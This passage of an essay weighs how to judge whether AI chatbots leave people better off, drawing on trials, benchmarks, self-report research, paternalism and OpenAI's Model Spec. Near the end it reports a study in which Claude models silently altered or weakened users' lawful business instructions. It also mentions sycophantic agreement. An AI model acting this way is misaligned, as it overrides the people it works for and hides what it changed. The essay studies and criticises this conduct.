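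People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not assign anyone to talk for longer. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's sites. All had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of the adults access to Therabot and put the others on a waiting list as a comparison group.

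After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the third group. These figures compare users with themselves eight weeks earlier, and many would have improved anyway, because people often answer an advertisement for help when they feel especially bad. If depression symptoms in the waiting-list group had fallen by 20%, Therabot would account for only about 31 of the 51 percentage points.

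Comparing users with people on a waiting list also can't show why the users improved. They got daily questions about how they felt, and they knew they were receiving the treatment. Staff read the conversations and were ready to step in, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot and is weak evidence about an unsupervised one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a more informative design, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. A difference in outcomes between the two chatbot groups would suggest that the therapy itself mattered, not just having something to talk to.

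Researchers haven't settled on what to use as a placebo in chatbot trials. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to review what trials have used.

### Use counted as benefit

Some researchers treat frequent use as a good result in itself. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellbeing app on several campuses, reports that students used the app 3.49 days a week, more than the required two, and describes this as a sign of the app's "intrinsic appeal". Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester but fell faster among students with the app, which is much better evidence that the app helped.

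The average of 3.49 days also seems to describe hardly anyone. The reported standard deviation is 3.46, almost the highest possible for values between 0 and 7. Unless one of the figures is wrong, nearly everyone's use must have been close to either none or every day.

The Therabot researchers made a similar inference when they took people's habit of starting conversations with the chatbot as a sign of a bond with it. They may well have been right, but people also used Therabot more at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night, so a rise in use could mean that someone was getting worse.

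### When the appeal fades and the attachment grows

In a trial that lasts only a few days, researchers may mistake novelty for benefit, as they might when an animal gets a new toy. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

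In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more than they did at first. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. A company that collected ratings only after first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy the warmth later.

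But people grew more attached. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, and their ratings were about 6 points higher with the warm versions. The ratings rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People who had talked to a warm version also became more interested in AI companionship.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to wanting something more while liking it less, and report that 23% of people showed that pattern. But about a quarter would show it by chance if each person's sadness and liking were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other. The comparison between warm and cold versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Sadness at saying goodbye is also only a rough measure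 of wanting, since people may be sad to leave a friend without craving the friend's company.

The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more just after a conversation, but the effect faded over the month. They made no measurable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The average difference was 0.00 standard deviations, and the large sample kept the 95% confidence interval narrow (–0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect was probably very small. An assessor who relied on how people felt at the end of each chat would have recorded a benefit that didn't appear in their emotional health after four weeks.

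The result concerns warm chatbots compared with cold ones, so both kinds could still be better or worse than no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people talk to the AI only once, but they did not randomly assign people between this group and the main trial. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned some of the 1,364 people in their three-week trial to have no chatbot, but their finding about social satisfaction also came from comparing two chatbots. The difference was small (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), and people with the flattering chatbot spent about as much time with others as people with the other one.

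### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from people who already use it is the most direct way to learn what it does for them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

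| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | –0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14, not statistically significant |
| Mood and general wellbeing | No significant change |
| Time spent working | No significant change |

Some people said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. This suggests that practical help from AI can replace small exchanges that keep people connected, even when they don't use it for company.

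The effect on loneliness is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, and when the true effect is much smaller than that, a statistically significant result tends to exaggerate it. Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who agrees to give up AI may expect to see more of their friends and therefore make more effort to see them.

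Dropout could also have biased the results. About 86% of those who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with only 74% of the comparison group. Money may explain the gap, because those who gave up AI could earn a bonus of $80 and the comparison group $5.71. If lonelier people stayed in the first group for the money but left the comparison group, the trial would understate the benefit of giving up AI. A different pattern of dropout could exaggerate it. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments can't account for unmeasured differences.

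People who used ChatGPT for longer each day did not benefit more from giving it up. This is some evidence against the idea, which Fang and colleagues' results might suggest, that long hours with a chatbot cause loneliness. People with older accounts did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

Mice that lost their enriched cages also seemed frustrated, whereas the people who gave up AI were no worse in mood and slightly less lonely. But these people had volunteered, were paid and knew they could have AI back in two weeks. Anyone who couldn't manage without it would probably have refused to take part. The sadness in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that losing a warm companion may be harder than losing help with spreadsheets. The Therabot trial can't settle this, because people could keep using the chatbot during the last four weeks,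 when the daily prompts had stopped.

### What happens later, and to whom

Two weeks after the break ended, people who had given up AI were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Only about 70% of the original participants answered the follow-up survey, but the result suggests that some effects may take longer to appear than many trials last.

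Longer studies are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. People who kept using AI for companionship had lower wellbeing later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But the study didn't randomly assign people to use AI this way, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left.

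An average can also hide people who got worse. Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by half a point for 60 of every 100 people and raises it by half a point for the other 40. The average falls by a tenth of a point, and a company could truthfully report that its product reduces loneliness. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 41.5% of the comments from people who gave up AI described better social contact, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed results. Dartmouth wrote that "all participants" using Therabot improved markedly, but it probably meant all three diagnostic groups, since it gave only averages.

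Some people would have got worse without the chatbot, so counting those who got worse isn't enough either. If a chatbot helps some people and harms others, its users' scores should usually vary more than the comparison group's, even if the averages are the same. Researchers can also decide beforehand which people they expect to be vulnerable. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether flattery had stronger effects on people with weaker social networks and found no sign that it did. Fang and colleagues found that having personal conversations was associated with less socialising among people who had socialised little to begin with. This finding came from one of many exploratory comparisons, so it needs repeating.

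### Scoring answers for flourishing

Trials take months, and companies release new models faster than that. Developers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring a model's answers. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions covering seven areas. Six are close to the domains in VanderWeele's questionnaire, and the seventh is faith and spirituality. Other AI models score the answers.

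The benchmark combines the seven areas with a geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of their scores, so that a high score in one area can't fully make up for a low score in another. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of about 71 but a geometric mean of about 66. A model that scored 0 in any area would have a total of 0.

This is a sensible way to prevent a model from neglecting an area, but the score depends on which areas people choose. A model that gave excellent advice about everything except faith would lose points even if it served only people with no interest in religion. People who design a farm assurance scheme face the same choice when they decide which measures to include and what minimum to set for each.

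The more basic limitation is that the score describes the answers, and no person's life enters into it. Several things have to happen before a good answer improves someone's life:

1. The person asks something like the benchmark's question.
2. They understand the answer and believe it.
3. They act on it.
4. The advice suits their circumstances, which the model may know little about.
5. Any benefit outweighs what they would have got by asking a friend or working it out themselves.

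A benchmark of this kind is like an inspection that checks whether a barn has straw without looking at the pigs. Straw usually helps, and a barn without it deserves attention, but pigs that have straw might still be ill. Similarly, an answer that praises friendship could score well on relationships even if the person was using the chatbot instead of phoning a friend.

Judge models can also be wrong. If a judge model and the model it scores learned from similar text, both may reflect the same ideas about what a good life involves, and their agreement would prove little. Human experts don't fully agree with one another. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

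The type of test also affects the score. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The company's latest models at the time also outperformed other leading models on one test of sycophancy. In another test, Opus 4.5 took over real conversations in which an older model might have been sycophantic, and corrected course appropriately 10% of the time. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, did so 37% of the time, but Anthropic found that its disagreement could feel excessive to users. Newer models have replaced both, but a company that publishes only one such test can still give a misleading picture.

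These tests are useful for catching dangerous answers before release, and no trial should expose people to such answers just to measure the harm. Researchers would have to validate a flourishing score like any other indicator to show that it also predicts how people fare. They could exclude any model that gives dangerous answers, randomly assign consenting people to high-scoring or low-scoring models, and measure the participants' flourishing some months later. If the two groups fared equally well, a higher score would be a poor reason to prefer a model.

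## What changes when the being can speak and decide for itself

To learn whether a chatbot with a high flourishing score leaves people better off, researchers would mostly have to ask them. VanderWeele's twelve questions do this directly, and nothing like them exists for hens. An objector might therefore argue that people don't need animal methods at all:

1. Keepers infer how animals are doing because animals can't tell them.
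2. People can say how they are doing.
3. What people say is accurate enough that nobody needs to infer it from their behaviour.

If so, an AI system that wants to know whether someone is flourishing should simply ask.

Keepers have to infer how animals are faring mainly because animals can't tell them. Even if a fish could speak, it couldn't report phenol that it can't detect. Most adults can say how they are, but newborn babies and many people with advanced dementia can't, and someone in despair may not want to. It is harder to settle whether people's answers are accurate enough.

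### How accurate self-reports are

A person can say what hurts, when it started and what has helped before. They can also report things with no reliable outward sign, such as whether their life seems to have a point. No indicator in animals is nearly as informative. But psychologists have found that people's answers also depend on how and when someone asks.

In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People said they were more satisfied on sunny days, but not if the interviewer had first mentioned the weather, apparently because they then allowed for its effect on their mood. The result became famous, but it may not hold in general. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless looked at answers from over a million Americans and found no reliable effect of weather on life satisfaction.

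The wording of a scale can matter more. In 1985 Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. For some, the answers ranged from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". For others, the lowest answer was "up to two and a half hours". In the first group, 16% said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second. People seem to take the middle of a scale as normal and place themselves around it. A question about how meaningful life is, from 0 to 10, leaves even more room for this effect, because hours of television can at least be counted.

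The order of questions can also affect the answers. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the general question came first (a correlation of –0.12), but closely related when the dating question came first (0.66). Similarly, if a chatbot asks a man about his life after an hour's conversation about his divorce, his answer may mostly reflect how he feels about the divorce.

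These faults do little damage in a randomised trial, where everyone gets the same questions in the same order, but they do more damage when a system judges one person and also chooses what to ask and when.

Illness and hardship can also change how people use a rating scale. Suppose a woman rates her health 7 out of 10, develops a chronic disease, and two years later rates it 7 again. She may feel as well as she did before, or she may now rate as a 7 what she would once have rated a 5, a shift researchers call recalibration. They can ask her to rate her earlier health again by today's standard. If she now gives it a 9, the new comparison suggests a two-point decline that her original ratings didn't show. But she may be remembering her old health as better than it was.

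Much adaptation to illness seems to be real. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people, and asked them about their mood several times a day for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, though healthy people expected to be much more miserable on dialysis. People have less room to recalibrate their answers when asked about their mood right now than when asked about their life as a whole. An assessor who assumed the patients were miserable because they were on dialysis would have been wrong, and could have corrected the mistake by asking them.

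### People who have learned to want little

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster describes a more troubling kind of adaptation, named after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. People may stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing the change, because wanting it is frustrating. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, and from learning what one likes by trying it. If welfare is getting what one wants, someone who has stopped wanting a thing in this way is no worse off without it.

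The economist Amartya Sen made the same point about poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time may limit their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small comforts, so their satisfaction understates what they lack. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers and 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen did not believe the widows were that much healthier. The survey alone can't prove him right, which is why he wanted to judge people's lives by what they can do and be, such as whether they are well nourished or can read.

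The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and lacked reliable clean water, and who apparently felt no anger about it until they learned from a government programme that things could be different. She also observes that people who have gained an ability, such as reading, seldom want to lose it. The caged hens that came to prefer the outdoor run after a few minutes in it are a modest parallel.

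Adaptive preferences are the best reason not to rely on self-report alone, but outsiders can easily apply the label to any choice they dislike. In 2002 the philosopher Uma Narayan discussed women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil outside. The women disliked parts of this life and valued others, and they understood what they would lose by refusing it. Some observers would have mistaken their compliance for contentment, and others for indoctrination. They would have had to talk to the women to learn that they had accepted a trade-off.

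### Answering back

A hen that rejects a floor can't dispute an experimenter's explanation of why she did so. Suppose an AI system notices that a user has stopped mentioning her friends, writes at four in the morning and uses short, flat sentences, and infers that she is depressed. If it asks, she may reply that she has a three-week-old baby, which explains all three signs, or that she hadn't noticed how low she was.

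She may also accept every observation but disagree with the standard used to judge her life. Perhaps she knows she is seeing less of her friends and thinks that is right for this year. Keepers have to decide which parts of an animal's life matter most, but she can decide much of that for herself. So even if the evidence about people and animals differs only in degree, as Brambell thought, she has an authority over what counts that no animal has.

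Her reply can still be wrong. People say they are fine out of habit or shame, or because they don't want a company to keep a record. A chatbot can also lead them, since someone told they sound lonely may start to feel lonely. The worst mistake would be to treat her denial as another symptom, because then nothing she said could count against the verdict. Asking her would be as useless as the diazepam checks that counted as a success however the mice behaved. Before asking, an assessor should know which answers would change its mind.

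### Scoring pain in people who can't report it

Doctors and nurses already assess people who can't speak with methods similar to those used on animals. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with very little pain relief, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt much pain. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial with 16 premature babies having heart surgery. Those who received fentanyl, a strong painkiller, had smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications.

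Nurses now score babies' pain from signs such as a bulging brow, squeezed eyes and a faster heartbeat. These scales have the same weakness as any indicator of animal welfare. In 2010 Rebeccah Slater and colleagues gave some newborns a sugar solution before a heel prick. It lowered their pain scores but had no significant effect on the brain activity the researchers used as a sign of pain. Babies can't tell us whether the sugar calmed their faces without relieving the pain or the brain recordings missed the relief.

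People with dementia have spent most of their lives able to say when something hurts. One common scale for assessing their pain is PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia). An observer gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, unhappy sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. A total of 2 or more suggests pain.

Researchers disagree about how good PAINAD is. *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6)*, which introduces a newer scale, reports that PAINAD has high validity, especially in matching what patients say. In *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, Smith and Harvey (2022) reviewed 51 studies with 5,924 participants and found only limited evidence for PAINAD, but moderate or strong evidence for several other measures. No measure was used more often than PAINAD in the trials they surveyed.

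Those grades depend heavily on how well researchers have tested a scale, and even a well-tested scale can perform poorly. Smith and Harvey rate the evidence for a system of coding facial movements as moderate, but its correlations in tests of construct validity were only 0.12 to 0.46, compared with 0.48 to 0.88 for PAINAD. In *Pain Assessment in Dementia*, McLennan, Winters and colleagues counted 26 observational tools and judged most of the studies behind them low quality.

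The PainChek app partly automates pain assessment. It scans a patient's face for three seconds to detect nine signs of pain, and a person then scores 33 more items by hand. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested it on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. Its scores correlated with scores on the PAINAD scale at 0.53 when patients were resting and 0.79 after they had moved. The same rater filled in both scales, which probably brought the scores closer together.

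Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable, but its results differed from those of two other scales. With patients at rest, 86% of PainChek assessments fell into the "no pain" category, while PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of the same group of patients and the Abbey scale in 43%. Because each has its own cut-off, the scales can rank patients in a similar order and still give different answers about who needs a painkiller.

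Two raters using PainChek on a resting patient chose the same category 78% of the time. But because so many patients were in one category, the raters would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was therefore only 0.15, although another measure that is less affected by lopsided data was 0.76.

Sampson and colleagues call self-report the gold standard for pain, yet they compared PainChek only with scales that observers fill in. Nearly two-fifths of the patients had mild or very mild dementia, and some of them could presumably have answered a question about pain. Only one of the 63 patients consented to the study personally, and relatives or staff agreed for the rest. But someone who can't consent to a study may still be able to say that her hip hurts.

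Asking people about their pain can give a different result from observing them. *Chronic pain in Alzheimer disease and the role of neuroimmune interactions* cites a study that found pain in 42% of people by their own ratings and 51.8% by PAINAD, an observational scale. The percentages don't show whether some people were unable to report their pain or observers mistook fear or confusion for pain.

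Unlike researchers who study hens, dementia researchers can check a pain scale against the reports of people who can still talk, then use it on people who no longer can. This assumes that severe dementia doesn't change how people show pain, and there is some evidence that it doesn't change their facial expressions.

Methods from animal welfare science fit people best where a person can't answer a particular question, and that depends on the question as well as the person. A man with moderate dementia may know whether he is in pain now but not how he slept last week. Even when he can't answer, the scales that score pain from his face measure it only at one moment, and no one has a way to score from his face whether his life is going well.

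### No natural habitat, and goods that mood can miss

Zoologists can compare a polar bear's life in a zoo with how polar bears live in the Arctic. No such baseline exists for people, because foragers, farmers and office workers all live human lives, and people have always changed their surroundings. Some needs do seem general, as the Romanian orphanages showed. But knowing that children need someone to hold them helps little in judging whether an adult should live in a village or a city, or marry or become a monk.

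People also care about things their feelings may not track. VanderWeele and Teubner argue that someone who has an AI system draw a picture gives up the activity of drawing, even if the result looks better. They count reasoning, creativity and relationships as parts of flourishing, not just ways to achieve it. On their account, many of AI's benefits are means to something else, while many of its threats are to flourishing itself. This warning is useful, but a benefit can be large even if it is only a means. For example, a correct diagnosis is a means to health, and may well be worth more than an afternoon of drawing.

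In 1974, Robert Nozick argued against relying on feelings by imagining a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. Many people would refuse, apparently because they want to write the novel, not just feel as though they had. But when Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine they were already in such a machine, close to half wanted to stay, so some of the reluctance may be attachment to the life one has. The others still wanted to leave, and an assessor could not learn why by measuring only their mood in the tank.

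### Experiments on people who know about them

Animal scientists learned much of what they know by making animals' lives worse. They raised mice in bare cages, kept hens hungry and shut mink out of their pools. Researchers may not do this to people. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 made voluntary consent essential in medical experiments, so researchers have to work with volunteers, who may differ from people who don't volunteer. They also can't knowingly expose volunteers to serious harm.

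Technology companies have sometimes experimented on people without asking permission. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some of its users fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to see whether this affected what they wrote. The experiment covered 689,003 users and found a very slight effect. Many people were angry about the lack of consent when they learned of the experiment in 2014. Yet companies change their products all the time to keep people on the site, usually without measuring the effect on anyone's mood, and this attracts less anger. The users' complaint was fair, and companies should respond by asking permission while continuing to measure how their products affect people.

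People who agree to an assessment know about it and may act differently as a result. In a Canadian hospital, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues found in 2014 that staff used hand-cleaning dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Animals react to observers too, and sheep hide their pain, but a sheep doesn't know what the observer's notes are for. A user who knows that sad messages might lead to a call to his mother can decide to write cheerful ones.

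A company could avoid this by assessing people secretly. It would see more natural behaviour, but the people couldn't correct its mistakes. Being able to correct the assessor is the main advantage people have over hens, so open assessment seems better even if it distorts some answers.

### Preferences as evidence

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and much of the field treats those values as preferences to be satisfied. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is a mistake. Part of their case concerns how systems infer preferences from choices. A common model holds that the probability of choosing an option c is

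P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where U is how much the person expects to value the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. If β is 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they nearly always choose the best option.

Suppose a woman applies for badly paid jobs nine times as often as for well-paid ones, because employers never answer her applications for the well-paid ones. With β set to 1, the formula implies that a badly paid job is worth 2.2 points more to her, since exp(2.2) is about 9. A system that didn't also model how she saw her chances would infer that she liked low pay. The formula also implies that adding a third option never changes the ratio of how often the first two are chosen, an assumption that failed with Bateson's hummingbirds.

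A better model of choice would fix some of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the deeper problem is that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences change. If someone changes their mind because they learned a fact, a system can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. But a person may also change after a religious conversion, or adapt to an oppressive home, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are necessarily better informed.

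Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI system should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. It accepts that some choices have no best answer, helps the person understand those choices, and leaves the decision to them. It gives weight to the person's values, which can take priority over a passing request, and it lets those values change. It also considers other people, and might refuse to help harm them.

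This approach treats preferences as evidence about what matters, as careful welfare scientists treat a hen's choice of floor. That is clearly better than treating every choice as something to satisfy. But it also lets values outrank requests, so a system that has misread someone's values could justify ignoring what that person asks for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in such standards to negotiate them. That would give the standards some legitimacy, but it wouldn't show whether a particular user meant what he said to an assistant.

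### A contented man in a well-run enclosure

Imagine a man who lives in a building that an AI system runs. The system cooks what he likes, finds agreeable company for him and sets him puzzles that are challenging but that he always solves eventually. He is healthy, sleeps well and rates his life 9 out of 10. He doesn't want to leave and has never wondered what is outside.

He would pass every test in animal welfare science. He doesn't pace, he would work to keep what he has, and by Dawkins's definition his welfare is good, since he is healthy and has what he wants. Many people would still think something had gone wrong. The system has arranged his successes and has probably shaped his wants. It would make a difference if he had chosen the building knowing what else there was, as a monk may choose a monastery. He might then be flourishing much more, even if he spent his days in exactly the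 same way.

Suppose an assessor correctly concludes that the man is doing badly. If a hen were doing badly, her keeper should change the housing. The keeper already decides everything about her life, so leaving her where she is would also be the keeper's decision. But the man can decide for himself, and moving him out against his will would replace his decision with someone else's.

There are still arguments for overriding a person's choices for his own good. People make predictable mistakes, which is partly why most countries require drivers to wear seat belts. His preferences also deserve less deference if the system he lives in produced them, because deferring to him might then mean deferring to the system.

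But the assessor may be wrong, and the man knows things about his life that no assessor does. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that choosing for oneself is part of living well. If so, forcing a better life on someone takes away part of what would make it better. The power to remove a man from a building where he is content could also be used to keep him in one where he is unhappy.

Mill considered a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and he is an adult in his right mind, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. By similar reasoning, it seems right to tell the man in the building how it works, including the puzzles, and offer him a month outside with the option of coming back. If he then returns, the assessor may still think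 he is doing badly but should leave him alone.

The system that runs the building, by contrast, has been interfering all along by managing what he wants and knows, and he never agreed to that. Making it stop would not be paternalism, even if he never asked anyone to.

Respecting a person's own decisions has exceptions for young children and for adults who temporarily can't decide for themselves. Many people would also accept brief interference to prevent a suicide. Interference is easier to justify when the person has consented in advance, as when an adult names a trusted contact in ChatGPT while well, knowing they might not welcome the contact's involvement later.

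VanderWeele and Teubner want AI products to ask users, after a certain time, whether they would be better off doing something else, and to send people back to friends, teachers and relatives. Mill would have little reason to object to that. But they also think developers should discontinue most or all chatbots built for companionship, which would take the option away from contented adults too. Trials so far have found small and mixed average effects, which are weak grounds for deciding on those adults' behalf. VanderWeele and Teubner's better argument is that these chatbots may harm others, since a person whose friends all prefer chatbots has fewer friends to talk to. That argument isn't paternalistic, but they acknowledge that it is harder to test.

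### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI faced the difference between judging and acting when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions run out. The new version has five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

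| Value | What it asks of the model |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Keep to firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is unsure |
| Human agency | Make people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves |
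| Care | Attend to the circumstances of those affected, and do dependable work |

OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation. Agency and care come fourth and fifth in the list, but that doesn't necessarily mean they matter least. The model doesn't always follow the user's intent, because OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their products within those limits, and users direct the model within what remains. So a company that earns money from its users still decides much of what they can ask for.

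The document explicitly warns against paternalism, in which a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It also warns against following instructions too literally or seeking immediate approval. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it and help him think it over. But it shouldn't act as if he has already changed his mind just because it predicts he will regret sending it. This is close to Mill's advice about the bridge.

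Mowshowitz broadly approves but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy because most people know they sometimes regret such emails, but the man in the building is a harder case because he would regret nothing. Mowshowitz also dislikes the removal of passages about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI described as retiring guidance on style. An assistant that cared about the man might at least consider mentioning the outside world.

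OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains this restraint. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. If they followed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The argument is sound but limited, because a company that defines harm and care for hundreds of millions of users already makes some of those decisions.

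Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits models don't yet fully follow the document.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) provides some evidence on how often models replace people's judgement with their own. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and checked whether each model changed or weakened the instructions without saying so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models.

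Some of these changes may have been meant to protect other people, such as employees covered by a new policy, which would not be paternalism towards the user. But making them silently is hard to defend in either case, because the user has no objection to answer and may not find out that a contract was altered until someone relies on it. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes, the model admitted in about three-quarters of cases to substituting its own judgement. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chatbots tend to agree with accusations.

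A model can also weaken people's judgement without overriding anyone, if they ask it to decide for them. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which presents the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, reports that the potential for this kind of harm appears to be increasing. OpenAI's first and fourth values conflict here. A woman who writes "just tell me whether to take the job" has made her intent clear, but a model that does as she asks may leave her a little less practised at deciding. It could ask once whether she would like to talk through the choice instead, and accept a no as her decision too.
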